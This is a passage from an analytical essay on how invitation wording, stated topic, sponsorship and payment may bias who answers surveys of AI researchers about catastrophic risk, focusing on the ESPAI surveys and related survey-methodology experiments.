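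The stated topic also affected how involved people said they were in the gun debate. Opponents of gun control reported more involvement when they thought the survey was about crime, while supporters reported slightly more when they thought it was about gun control. Answers about threatening situations also varied with the topic. People who had heard that the survey was about gun control reported being out alone after dark more often, and those who had heard that it was about crime were a little more likely to recall crimes in their neighbourhood.

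The stated sponsor had the clearest effect. Some questions appeared in both surveys, so Tourangeau and colleagues could count how often a person's answers moved in a direction that gun owners would like. When the gun owners' coalition was the supposed sponsor, the quarter of respondents who liked it least averaged 1.11 such changes, and the quarter who liked it most averaged 1.50. The researchers found no clear pattern of this kind for the other sponsors. They think respondents were trying to help an organisation they sympathised with.

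Liking the sponsor also made people less likely to give the same answer to every question in a grid, a common sign of carelessness. Interest in the topic brought no such benefit. The most interested quarter of respondents were the most likely to have skipped a question, and about 31% of them did.

An earlier experiment by Galesic and Tourangeau suggests that a survey's announced subject can lead people to interpret its questions more broadly. They presented the same questions about workplace incidents as either a "Sexual Harassment Survey" from a feminist organisation or a "Work Atmosphere Study" from a neutral one. People given the harassment version judged every incident more likely to be harassment, even mild ones such as a colleague failing to share information. A survey on AI catastrophe might similarly lead respondents to count more futures as extremely bad.

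### When a new title changes little

Adding COVID-19 to a survey's title did not raise the response rate in the United States, even though the COVID-19 postcards a year earlier look like strong evidence that naming a worrying subject raises it. *Experimental Effects of Advance Postcards, Survey Title, Questionnaire Length, and Questionnaire Content* (DeBell, 2022) reports a mail survey of 8,000 people and households between January and June 2021. All had been invited to the 2020 ANES, and half had answered it. DeBell called the survey the "National Study of Households" for half of the sample and the "National Study of Households, Families & Covid-19" for the rest.

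The response rate was 57.7% with the short title and 55.5% with the long one. Among those who had ignored the ANES, the rates were 35.1% and 31.9%. Neither difference was quite significant, but both point the opposite way from the Canadian result. The longer title also mentioned families and was more cumbersome, so the mention of the virus may not have contributed to the differences.

DeBell also varied the questions themselves, sending some people a one-page questionnaire with political questions and others one without any. The response rates were 58.0% and 58.9%, and among those who had ignored the ANES they were almost identical, at 36.9% and 36.8%. This is evidence against the idea that political content drives reluctant people away, since recipients could read the whole page before deciding whether to respond. However, DeBell compared only response rates, and the Ontario experiment shows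 that samples can differ even when their response rates are equal.

In *Effects of survey response mode, purported topic, and incentives on response rates*, Anderson, Jans and colleagues also found that the topic had little effect. They wrote to 4,000 people with fishing licences on the US Pacific coast and said the survey was about either saltwater fishing or recreation in general. In total, 858 people answered the initial questions, and the response rate did not differ significantly between the topics. But including $2 or $5 with the letter roughly tripled the odds of an answer.

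Anderson and colleagues point out that saltwater fishing is a kind of recreation, and that everyone on their list had some interest in fishing. Similarly, catastrophic risk is one part of the future of AI, and everyone who publishes at NeurIPS has some interest in AI. Changing the announced subject from progress to risk might therefore make less difference than changing it from shopping malls to birds. However, some AI researchers may dismiss catastrophic risk as science fiction, which could make the announced subject matter more to them than it does to anglers.

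### Why the results differ

The experiments with published response rates differ in several ways besides their topics.

| Experiment | Form of invitation | Payment | Response rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and colleagues | Postcard | Prize draw | COVID-19 1.65%, health 0.49% |
| DeBell | Letter with questionnaire | $5 enclosed, $20 promised in later reminders | With COVID-19 55.5%, without 57.7% |
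| Anderson and colleagues | Letter | None, $2 or $5 | 21% overall, no significant difference by topic |
| Tourangeau and colleagues | Email from a panel company | Points or prize games | Gun control 67.0%, crime prevention 67.8% |

The topic greatly changed the response rate only where people had little other reason to answer. Canadian households in March 2020 received an unexpected postcard offering a small chance of a prize, so interest in the virus could easily determine whether they responded. DeBell's recipients received $5 in advance and up to six mailings. Web panel members had already agreed to answer surveys on any subject for a reward.

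Panel members may not notice the topic. In the panel for which Tourangeau and colleagues had records, the typical member received 1.5 invitations a week, and people who receive so many may stop reading the details. The experiment also began with people who had just completed another survey, only about 4% of those invited from one panel and 15% from the other. People who answer surveys only when the subject appeals to them had probably dropped out before the researchers varied the topic.

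The studies also differ in how prominently they presented the topic. COVID-19 was the main subject of the Canadian postcard but only the last item in DeBell's longer title. Tourangeau and colleagues stated their topic in the text of the email and in bold on the survey's opening page, but the email came from the panel company as usual. They conclude that researchers still need to find out how prominent a topic must be before it affects participation.

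The form of the invitation could matter because people who receive a paper questionnaire can judge it by its questions, whatever the title. This might explain why DeBell's title had little effect, but it cannot explain the birding result, which also came from a mail survey. Timing could also matter, since Kennedy and colleagues mailed their postcards in the first weeks of the pandemic, before people grew tired of COVID-19 surveys.

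The web panel's high response rate also reduced the potential for nonresponse bias, as the covariance formula implies. If two equally large groups have response rates five percentage points apart, the respondents will split about 52 to 48 at the panel's average rate of 67%, but about 58 to 42 at the 2023 ESPAI's 15%. Even if the gun control wording had affected panel members' decisions to respond as much as a risk wording affects AI researchers' decisions, it would have changed the sample less.

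Most of these explanations are guesses, since comparing separate experiments cannot isolate the effect of any one difference between them. The exception is payment, which the birding experiment varied at random. The bias fell when people were paid.

### From households to inboxes

Like the Canadian households, people who are emailed an AI survey have not joined a panel and have no obligation to the organisers, and most of them ignore the request. The ESPAI's $50 reward makes it more like the American surveys, but the comparison is imperfect because cash in an envelope is visible at once, whereas a person who deletes an email unread never learns about a reward mentioned in its text.

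Some people may see only the subject line of an invitation email. Keusch, in *The role of topic interest and topic salience*, cites a 1997 finding that people's interest in the topic named in the subject line strongly influences whether they open the message or delete it. A topic in the subject line could therefore act like the words on the Canadian postcard, while the same topic in the email's third paragraph might have almost no effect. The finding may be out of date, because emails from strangers were much less of a nuisance in 1997.

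How people respond to even a vague invitation depends on their interest in the broad subject it names, which can vary a great deal. Gummer, Bartholomäus and Weiß (2026), in *Respondents’ Preferred Survey Topics*, asked members of three German samples to rate how interesting they would find questions on nine or ten subjects, on a scale from 1 to 7. In a sample of 4,336 people from a panel that recruits at random from population registers, political attitudes and participation came second to last, with an average of 4.52. The average was 2.11 among people with low political interest and 6.21 among those with high political interest.

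The ranking also depended on how people had joined the sample. Among 843 people recruited through Facebook or Instagram advertisements, politics tied for first place with an average of 5.84. Volunteers can therefore favour a subject that most of the population finds boring. Gummer and colleagues measured stated interest among people who were already answering surveys, so their figures do not show how many would have ignored an invitation.

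People may also misunderstand a broad label. In one of the German samples, Gummer and colleagues showed each person three questions and asked which of the listed subjects each belonged to. Only 56% matched all three as the researchers intended. Some AI researchers may take "the future of AI" to mean extinction, while others may expect questions about benchmarks. Leaving out the word "risk" would make little difference to those who think of extinction straight away.

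None of these experiments involved AI researchers. *Invitation appeals and STEM academic scientists research participation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) covers the closest population, reporting six randomised experiments on scientists in four fields at leading US research universities. The experiments tested how "information" and "representation" appeals affected response rates. The effects were mixed and depended on the context, including polarization, so applying a single number from the Canadian postcards to computer scientists is risky.

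AI researchers who dismiss the risks also differ from Canadians who thought the government was exaggerating. A survey about the dangers of AI concerns the researchers' own work, and some of them have argued about the subject in public. They might be more eager than the Canadian doubters to correct the record, or more suspicious of whoever is running the survey.

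## What do invitations to AI surveys tell the people who receive them?

The ESPAI's organisers have tried not to reveal in their invitations that the survey covers AI risk. In 2016, they did not mention the survey's content or goals. In 2023, they described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the team "obscured the topic in the invitation".

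The 2023 wording accurately describes much of the survey. Respondents predicted when AI would be able to assemble Lego from instructions, write a bestselling novel and do every task better than human workers. But nearly everyone who finished also answered two questions about outcomes as bad as human extinction, and recipients had no reason to expect those questions from the stated topic.

### Six emails in two weeks

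Most of the 20,066 people on the organisers' list could receive six emails: an announcement on 10 October 2023, an invitation on 15 October, and reminders on 17, 20, 22 and 23 October. The survey closed on 24 October.

The other tenth of the list took part in a pilot to test whether payment would raise the response rate. The organisers put the addresses in random order and offered $50 to the first 1,003 people and nothing to the next 1,003 (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone, including the people they had first asked to answer for free. They could have tested the effect of the stated topic in the same way, but Grace and colleagues report no such comparison.

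| Part of the emails | What recipients read | What it could reveal about the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | "The future of AI progress" | That the survey probably involved forecasts |
| Names and affiliations | Some of the organisers, with the University of Oxford, the University of Bonn and AI Impacts | Little to most people, but a good deal to anyone who knew the organisers' other work |
| Links | Earlier rounds of the ESPAI | The earlier questions, to anyone who read far enough |
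| Reward | $50 or an equivalent donation | Nothing |
| Privacy | A promise to anonymise the results | Perhaps that some questions were sensitive |

The organisers invited questions in the announcement and discussed concerns with the researchers who replied. A suspicious recipient could therefore ask what the survey covered.

Each invitation contained a private link, so concerned researchers could not share the survey with like-minded colleagues as easily as they could with an open link.

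Recipients in most countries could take the reward as a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to one of 15 charities. In some countries the payment company allowed only donations, and the organisers noted this in the invitation. In those countries, the reward probably did less to persuade people who had no interest in the topic.

### What a curious recipient could find out

According to Grace, recipients could still have learned more by recognising the organisers, remembering an earlier round, following the links, or opening the survey and looking at the first pages without answering.

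The links did not make extinction risk prominent. One led to the abstract of the 2016 paper, which concerns only when AI might reach various milestones. The other led to AI Impacts' web page *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which mentions extinction only after much other material. Grace doubts that recipients worked out the subject from these pages. That is probably right for people who only glanced at them, but the links also gave recipients the survey's name, and anyone who searched for it could have found news stories about the survey's extinction figures.

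People who opened the survey could see up to three pages of questions before they had to answer one, and only the third page mentioned human extinction. Someone who disliked the subject could therefore see it and leave without answering anything.

AI Impacts expects that most recipients did not know about the risk questions until they opened the survey. This is plausible, but it is an inference from the content of the emails, and the organisers do not report asking any recipients what they thought the survey was about. Some people may have guessed, because the emails arrived a few months after two widely publicised open letters about the dangers of AI. In October 2023, the phrase "the future of AI" could bring catastrophe to mind more easily than in 2016.

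A vague invitation also hides less about the topic as a survey becomes better known. The first ESPAI paper was the 16th most discussed scientific paper of 2017, according to Grace. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that when the 2023 results appeared, headlines in January 2024 repeated versions of the claim that there was a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity. That September, TIME published a profile of Grace that described her surveys (Pillay, 2024). A researcher who had seen any of this coverage might recognise the survey from Grace's name or the survey's title.

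Recipients may also recognise the survey from an earlier invitation. The 738 people who answered in 2022 were 17% of those contacted, so the organisers must have written to about 4,300 people. Even if all of them were also on the 2023 list, nearly four-fifths of that list had not received the 2022 invitation. In a later round at the same six venues, a much larger share of recipients would have been invited before, because the 2023 emails went to almost everyone who had published there in 2022, and researchers who publish regularly would be on the new list too.

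This complicates comparisons between rounds, because the organisers can't keep the topic equally hidden every year, even if they use the same wording. If the median estimate changed in a later round, researchers might have changed their minds, or more of them might have known the survey's topic when they were invited.

### The missing 2024 results

The 2024 round could show how much this matters, but AI Impacts does not appear to have published its results as of December 2026. In July 2025, Grace replied to AlexChalk's forum question, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), that the results should be out soon. Her later *FAQ* still describes them as coming soon.

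Grace says the other rounds were very similar to the 2023 one, apart from some added questions, more venues and minor changes in how the team contacted people. The 2024 invitation was therefore presumably vague too, but the organisers added a link that people who did not want to take part could use to quickly explain why.

Out of tens of thousands of recipients, 12 used the link to explain why they declined. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research: advocacy for slowing AI progress, and attention to "long-term" risks at the expense of systemic problems. At least these two people seem to have known quite well what the survey was about. Twelve volunteers can't show how common such refusals are, since most people who delete an email won't click a link to explain themselves. But they do show that vague wording did not hide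 the subject from everyone, and that some people who recognised it stayed away.

### How other surveys approached AI researchers

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey on whether AI systems could have experiences of their own, described its topic to invitees even more vaguely than the ESPAI did. Its neutrally worded emails mentioned only a connection with AI. They went to a random selection of 10,550 authors in May 2024, all of whom had published in 2022, at many of the same venues the ESPAI drew from. Like the ESPAI, the survey offered $50. Of the 9,407 people who received the emails, 6.2% answered at least one question.

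For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues contacted all 2,652 authors from the 2018 ICML and NeurIPS conferences, and 524 took part in autumn 2019. The median respondent gave extremely bad outcomes a 2% chance. The median was 5% in the ESPAI rounds of 2016 and 2022, so a steady change in researchers' opinions cannot easily explain the lower figure. Self-selection could explain it if the 2019 survey attracted fewer concerned people. But Zhang and colleagues also changed many of the ESPAI's questions, which could account for a gap of three percentage points.

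A comparison of the people who answered with those who didn't showed no worrying signs of response bias. For example, 91% of respondents and 89% of nonrespondents were men. But the men who answered may still have held different opinions from the men who didn't.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of natural language processing researchers, recruited openly through a public website and a call for participation sent to the mailing list of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The organisers also wrote personally to 568 authors who had published at least eight qualifying papers since 2019, and promised to donate $10 to a non-profit for each respondent. An open call reaches people who would not be on anyone's list, but organisers cannot tell who saw it and ignored it.

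Only one of the survey's roughly 30 main questions concerned catastrophe. Of the 327 respondents, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The other questions covered many other topics, so respondents' opinions about catastrophe were probably not their main reason for taking part.

O'Donovan and colleagues' 2025 survey had about 4,250 respondents, roughly 50% more than the 2023 ESPAI, but a response rate of only 4%. AI Impacts, which runs the ESPAI, says that O'Donovan and colleagues selected the population themselves, without making the selection transparent, and do not appear to report any effort to reduce or measure nonresponse bias. This is one survey team criticizing another's work, but the low response rate does leave more room for bias.

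| Survey | How the organisers reached people | Share who answered |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 ESPAI | Emails about "the future of AI progress", with $50 | 15% |
| *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* | Emails with no topic beyond AI, with $50 | 6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Contact with every author from two conferences | 20% |
| *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* | Open calls and personal emails, with a $10 donation | 5% of the target population |
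| O'Donovan and colleagues | Methods similar to the ESPAI's | 4% |

The last column doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the surveys also differ in year, length and number of reminders. People invited to the May 2024 survey on subjective experience may also have been tired of the subject, since many of them had probably received the ESPAI's six emails the previous October.

A standing panel avoids part of the problem because people join before they know what each questionnaire will cover. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes one such panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the Forecasting Research Institute questions the same group repeatedly. Its recent questionnaires have covered robotics, the economy, geopolitics and AI research. The ninth, from May and June 2026, was about major risks. In the institute's *Forecasting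 Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 62% probability that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050.

Few members can have joined LEAP just to answer that questionnaire. But people who agree to make repeated forecasts about AI must care about its future more than most researchers do, and members can still skip a round that annoys them. Much of the self-selection in a panel therefore happens when people join. The 62% also can't be compared with the ESPAI's 5%, because 50 deaths is a far lower threshold than extinction.

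The wording of an invitation also matters to people who read a survey's results. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 on a survey in which more than half of the researchers who took part favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In the 2023 ESPAI, only 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Researchers may well have become more worried in three years of rapid progress, and the two surveys asked different questions. But if the organisers of the later survey had announced that it was about pausing AI, people who want a pause might also have been keener to answer. Readers who see only the percentage cannot tell how much each of these contributed to the difference.

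### Samples recruited with risk in the open

Some surveys are openly about risk, or recruit heavily among people who work on it. They might seem to show what would happen if the ESPAI's organisers mentioned extinction in their invitation emails.

The most extreme result comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% range, and the mean was 50.5%. The survey adapted the question from the 2023 ESPAI, where the median among 1,321 researchers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

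The paper gives several reasons for the gap. The audience was self-selected and came from a different population than published AI researchers. The organisers had added a remark about AI development continuing "unimpeded", and they offered ranges to choose from, whereas ESPAI respondents typed a number. AI had also advanced for more than two years in between. Attending an evening public event is also a bigger commitment than answering a 16-minute survey, and unlike the survey, it doesn't offer $50 to attract people who find the subject dull. The Harvard figure shows how concerned a group can be when interest in the risk brought it together, but it doesn't estimate the effect of adding one word to an email.

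*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, a 2024 survey of experts on ways to reduce systemic risks from AI, lets us separate whom the organisers invited from who chose to respond. AI safety experts made up 35.6% of the people the organisers targeted and 38.2% of the 76 who responded. That is 29 safety experts, compared with the 27 expected if all groups had responded at the same rate. Safety experts were only about 12% more likely to respond than everyone else, and with so few people, the difference could easily be chance.

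The sample contained many safety experts mainly because the organisers had invited many. The survey stated its risk topic openly, so this is mild evidence that the topic did not make people who work on safety much more likely to respond than others. But everyone invited had relevant expertise, so the topic presumably interested the others too. A person's field is also only a rough guide to their opinion, so the more worried experts within each field could have responded more readily without changing each field's share of the sample.

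*Expert Survey* (2025), which covered research priorities in AI reliability and security, had a less balanced mix of respondents. Its organisers approached roughly equal numbers of specialists in each research category, but some categories consistently received fewer responses. They suggest that their own networks may have influenced who took part, or that recipients may have forwarded the survey to people outside the original list. With 53 respondents, a few forwarded emails could have changed the mix considerably.

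Severin Field's *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about AI safety itself, and 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. They do not seem much more worried than the ESPAI's respondents, 70% of whom wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. However, a person can easily agree with one of these statements and reject the other.

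The choice of whom to invite can affect a survey's results, however the invitation is worded. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) surveyed four groups separately. One was participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, who were mostly theorists and often sceptical of claims that progress would be easy. Another was the 100 most cited authors in the field, who were older than the average academic and mostly did technical work. If one of these groups had received a letter about risk and the other a letter about progress, nobody could have told whether a difference in their answers came from the letters or from the groups.

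All the comparisons between surveys have this problem. A survey's result depends on who was invited, who answered and what they were asked, and the surveys above differ in all three. Recruiting openly around AI risk can produce a very worried sample, as at Harvard, but it need not strongly favour safety specialists, as the survey on systemic risks shows. The comparisons do not show how the ESPAI's respondents would have changed if the organisers had mentioned extinction.

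### What vagueness costs

A vague invitation gives people less reason to answer. In the Canadian experiment with postcards, naming COVID-19 and showing a picture of the virus more than tripled the response. An AI researcher who would gladly answer a survey on extinction may delete an email about "AI" in general. The survey on subjective experience didn't name its subject in the invitation, and its 6% response fits this explanation, although its organisers can't know how many more people would have answered if they had named it.

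Vague wording that loses respondents may be worthwhile if it makes the sample more representative, but it does not always do so. In the earlier example, 400 concerned researchers put the risk at 16% and 600 dismissive ones put it at 1%, so the true mean is 7%. If 12% of the concerned and 8% of the dismissive answered a vague invitation, the sample would have 48 of each and a mean of 8.5%. If naming the risk doubled both response rates, there would be 96 of each and the mean would still be 8.5%, so the vague wording would have halved the sample without reducing the bias.

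The bias depends on the ratio between the two groups' response rates. If naming the risk doubled the response rate of concerned researchers but raised that of dismissive ones only from 8% to 12%, the mean would be about 9.6%, and the vague wording would be better. Vague wording reduces the bias only if it deters concerned researchers proportionally more than dismissive ones.

People may also leave a survey when its subject finally appears. In the survey on subjective experience, 14% of the researchers who started did not complete every part. In the ESPAI, 27% of respondents did not finish in 2022 but only 5% in 2023, although the organisers concealed the risk questions in both years. The break-off rate must therefore depend heavily on something else, such as the survey's design or payment.

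Organisers can learn more from break-off than from silence. If Clara, the invented dismissive researcher, deletes a letter about extinction, she looks like everyone else who did not reply. If she starts a survey on AI progress and leaves at the first question about extinction, the organisers can see where she left and what she had already answered. A vague invitation can therefore let them measure some self-selection that they would otherwise not see.

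Distrust could be a more lasting problem. A researcher who expected questions about benchmarks may feel tricked when asked about the end of humanity, and may ignore the next invitation or warn colleagues about it. This would hardly matter for a one-off survey, but the ESPAI's organisers return to much the same population, so any resentment would affect later rounds. It would be strongest among people who object to the subject. There is little direct evidence that this has happened. Two people who explained their refusal in 2024 objected to the likely uses of the research, and Grace does not report any complaints about being misled.

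### A broad description or a misleading one?

People need to know what they are agreeing to before they can give informed consent to a survey, and researchers who send a vague invitation deliberately withhold some of that information. Professional codes allow this within limits. The American Association for Public Opinion Research's code of ethics, for example, bars researchers from making false or misleading claims about a study's sponsorship or purpose and requires them to answer participants' questions truthfully. If revealing something could bias the answers, researchers may say that they cannot disclose it or will do so only after the study.

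The invented sponsors in Tourangeau and colleagues' experiment were clearly false. The ESPAI's organisers used real names and affiliations, linked to earlier surveys and named a topic that covers most of their questions.

A true description of a survey can still mislead people if it leads them to expect something false that would affect their decision to take part. "A survey of technical milestones in AI" would mislead in this way, because it would suggest that the survey contained nothing about social consequences. "The future of AI progress" is more defensible but not ideal, because "progress" suggests a focus on what AI will be able to do, and a reader could reasonably be surprised by a question about extinction. "The future of AI and its effects on society" would describe the questionnaire better and still contain no alarming words.

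The Ethics Committee of the University of Bonn approved the 2023 ESPAI. The committee presumably considered the risks to participants small, since the survey takes about 15 minutes and the results are anonymous. But invited researchers may also care about how others will use their answers. Someone who thinks surveys of extinction risk distort public debate might not want to contribute to a statistic that could be used in headlines, even anonymously and for $50.

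Vague invitations create a conflict between representativeness and consent. They reduce bias by getting answers from people who would have refused if they had known the subject, but these people's consent is also the most doubtful. In the 2023 ESPAI, a respondent who objected to the compulsory question about long-run outcomes had to answer it or abandon the survey.

Organisers can ease the conflict by keeping the email broad and then stating on the survey's opening page that some questions concern possible benefits and harms of AI, including very severe ones. People would know this before giving any answers, and the organisers could count how many left at that point. The drawback is that the statement might affect the answers of everyone who stayed.

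## Could ties to the AI safety community attract or deter respondents?

Survey organisers can leave extinction out of the invitation, but they still have to say who they are. The sponsor's name can affect a survey in three ways. First, a prestigious sponsor makes people more willing to answer, whatever they think about AI. If this effect is equal for everyone, it shrinks any existing bias in who responds, as a payment would. Second, sympathy or hostility towards the sponsor depends on people's opinions about AI, so it changes who responds. A concerned researcher may want to help an organisation that works on AI safety, while a dismissive one may not want to supply it with statistics. Third, a sponsor's known agenda can change the answers of people who would have taken part anyway, which is a measurement effect.

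### Prestige by post and by email

Some of the evidence that a sponsor's prestige increases response is old. Tourangeau and colleagues cite work from the late 1970s in which people responded more readily to government agencies than to other sponsors, and more readily to the US Census Bureau than to a university.

A respected name seems to help less by email. *Methods to increase response to postal and electronic questionnaires*, a review of randomised trials, found no evidence that university sponsorship raises response to electronic questionnaires. In two trials with 3,845 participants, the odds of a response were 0.84 times as high with a university sponsor (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.01). That would lower a 15% response rate to about 13%, though the interval just includes no effect. Showing a university's logo on every page made no clear difference. In six trials with more than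 28,000 participants, a senior or well-known signatory multiplied the odds by only 1.09, which could easily be chance.

The sender's gender mattered more than any of these. In two small trials, the odds of responding to a male investigator were 0.55 times the odds of responding to a female one. The University of Oxford's name may therefore have attracted fewer respondents to the ESPAI than its organisers hoped.

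### Supporters of a charity

Groves, Presser and colleagues (2012) tested the effect of sympathy for a survey's sponsor in *Support for the Survey Sponsor and Nonresponse Bias*. They mailed a survey to people with known levels of support for the March of Dimes, an American charity for the health of mothers and babies. Some letters named the charity as the sponsor, and others named the University of Michigan.

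More people responded when the letter named the university as sponsor than when it named the charity. Supporters of the charity were more likely to respond than other people, and, surprisingly, the difference was the same whichever sponsor was named. Both surveys therefore overrepresented supporters and gave biased results on questions related to support, and the bias was larger when the charity was named.

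Under the covariance formula, the same gap in response rates produces more bias when fewer people answer. This suggests why the bias could differ even though support had the same effect on participation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the people invited are supporters. If 45% of supporters and 35% of the others answer the university, supporters make up 56% of its respondents. If 25% and 15% answer the charity, the gap is still 10 percentage points, but supporters make up 63% of its respondents.

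This cannot be the whole explanation. Groves and colleagues found that the strength of the link between support and nonresponse predicted the size of the bias poorly. They concluded that a model with a single common cause will not always work and that analysts need to include several characteristics of the people invited.

The experiment suggests that a neutral sponsor can reduce bias in an AI survey without removing it. Researchers who sympathise with the AI safety community might be more likely to answer any survey about the future of AI, even one that names only a university as its sponsor. But the experiment provides little evidence on whether hostility to a sponsor deters respondents, because few people object to a charity for babies.

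Partisan sponsors are a closer match, and experiments with them have mostly found small effects. *The Impact of Partisan Sponsorship on Political Surveys* (Tourangeau, Presser and Sun, 2014) reports only minor effects in three experiments. The earlier gun control experiment found no significant difference in response rates between its sponsors. The American exit polls are an exception, since media logos brought in a disproportionate number of Democrats. Voters in those polls met an interviewer carrying the logo, which is much harder to overlook than an affiliation in an email signature.

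### Answers that suit the letterhead

In a 1999 experiment by Norenzayan and Schwarz, students read about mass murder cases and explained the murderers' motives. Half of the questionnaires had the letterhead of an "Institute of Personality Research" and half had that of an "Institute of Social Research". Students who saw the personality institute's letterhead wrote more about the murderer's personality, and those who saw the social institute's letterhead wrote more about the murderer's situation.

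A murder has many causes, and people asked about one in conversation usually mention the causes they think the other person wants to know about. The students may have been doing this, rather than flattering anyone or hiding their real opinions. Tourangeau and colleagues point out that this habit can easily lead people to give answers that support the researchers' aims.

Galesic and Tourangeau (2007) found signs of several such processes in their workplace experiment, *What is Sexual Harassment?* A feminist sponsor and a title about sexual harassment made people more likely to see incidents as harassment. These people also reported fewer incidents unrelated to harassment, perhaps because they thought these were irrelevant, and more incidents that clearly were harassment, perhaps because the title helped them remember. They also said most of the incidents would bother them more.

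That experiment changed the sponsor and the title together, so it cannot show how much the sponsor contributed. The letterhead experiment isolates the sponsor's effect better, but it used an open question, which leaves more room for interpretation than a request for a number.

Respondents' beliefs about the organisers' agenda should matter most when a question is vague. The ESPAI's question on long-run outcomes mentions human extinction, so respondents know what the organisers have in mind even if they don't recognise who the organisers are. Another question is about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent who associates the organisers with extreme scenarios might interpret "disempowerment" differently from one who thinks the survey comes from an economics department.

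Recognition could also push answers up or down. A sympathetic respondent might give a higher probability to help the cause, and a hostile one might enter zero in protest. In the gun control experiment, partisan sponsors seemed to move people further towards the side they already favoured, though the result was not quite statistically significant.

A university's name does not necessarily solve this problem, because official sponsors have connotations too. Tourangeau and McNeeley argued in 2003 that the government letterhead on the American crime victimisation survey may lead people to think of crime in a narrow, official sense and leave out domestic violence. AI researchers who see a university's name might similarly stick to conventional scenarios.

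### Who was behind the ESPAI

The 2023 emails named Oxford, Bonn and AI Impacts. None of these names mentions safety or risk, but AI Impacts has close links with people who worry about AI catastrophe.

Grace and colleagues report that the money came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which have both supported work on reducing risks from advanced AI. Scientific American describes Open Philanthropy as one of several backers of AI Impacts that promote effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources and treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace and colleagues do not list the funders among the details in the emails, so the funding could affect only recipients who already knew about it or looked it up.

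The earlier rounds had more recognisable ties to the AI safety community. In 2022, Katja Grace could also use the names of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford centre that studied threats to human survival, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has warned about superhuman AI for many years. MIRI's logo is a good test of whether such ties strongly attract or deter AI researchers.

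### The 2022 logo trial

Grace informally checked whether the institutions attached to the 2022 survey affected its response rate. The AI Impacts *FAQ* reports that she sent the survey under various combinations of Oxford, FHI, MIRI, AI Impacts and no institution, and that every combination of logos got a response rate of 8–9%. This was before most of the reminders, which raised the final rate to about 17%.

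Grace also varied the stated affiliations, and these results were less even. Oxford alone did especially well, and Oxford together with FHI did especially badly. Grace found no sensible pattern across the combinations and thinks the differences were noise, though the gap between these two could suggest to some readers that safety organisations put people off.

Noise is a plausible explanation because she sent the emails in very small batches. If the true response rate is 8.5%, a batch of 100 emails will often produce anywhere from 3 to 14 replies. Reliably distinguishing an 8% response rate from a 10% one would take about 3,200 people per version, but the whole 2022 survey went to only about 4,300.

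Grace also sent the batches one after another and adjusted each new batch based on earlier results. She wanted to raise the response rate rather than measure the effect of a logo, so she concentrated on the versions that seemed promising, which makes the figures harder to interpret. A version that does badly by chance in its first batch may never be sent again, leaving its response rate misleadingly low. Batches sent in different weeks may also get different response rates because of researchers' deadlines or holidays. And because she changed other parts of the invitation at the same time, a good subject line could have hidden the effect of an unpopular logo.

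The trial still provides some evidence about large effects. Grace says she thinks she would have noticed if the MIRI or AI Impacts logos had notably encouraged people to take part. This is reasonable for a large effect, since even a careless trial would probably have shown it if MIRI's logo had doubled the response rate.

But similar response rates can come from different mixes of respondents, as in the Ontario experiment on voting. The table uses the earlier example of 400 concerned and 600 dismissive researchers, whose true mean is 7%. It shows three invented reactions to a logo, all with a response rate of 8.5%.

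| Reaction to the logo | Concerned respondents | Dismissive respondents | Mean estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cares about it | 34 | 51 | 7.0% |
| It attracts the concerned and deters the dismissive | 52 | 33 | 10.2% |
| It provokes the dismissive and bores the concerned | 16 | 69 | 3.8% |

The trial is therefore better evidence about prestige, which should affect the overall response rate, than about sympathy and hostility, whose effects on that rate can cancel out. Grace reports the response rates under each logo but not the risk estimates. If the organisers recorded which version each person received, comparing those estimates would be an easy and useful check, though the small batches would limit what it could detect.

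### Did recipients recognise the organisers?

One of Grace's other reasons for doubting that recognition had much effect is the 2016 survey, which ran when MIRI was much less famous and hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a response rate of 21% for that survey, and the rate in 2023 was 15%. Yet the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both years. If recognition had inflated the 2023 median, it would probably have been higher than the 2016 one.

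This is a fairly good argument against a large effect, but the median is not very sensitive because many people give round numbers. In 2023, 58% of respondents put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more. That share could have been as low as 51% without changing the median, so a moderate increase in the number of concerned respondents might not affect it.

The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. Most of this rise is probably a real change of opinion in the field, but the survey could also have attracted more sympathetic people as it became better known. The response rate may have fallen partly because some researchers recognised the survey and refused, although the 2023 survey also went to many more people at a wider range of venues.

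FHI was not obscure in 2016 either, as its director, Nick Bostrom, had published the bestseller *Superintelligence* two years earlier. If the 2016 emails named FHI, that round is not a clear example of a survey by unknown organisers.

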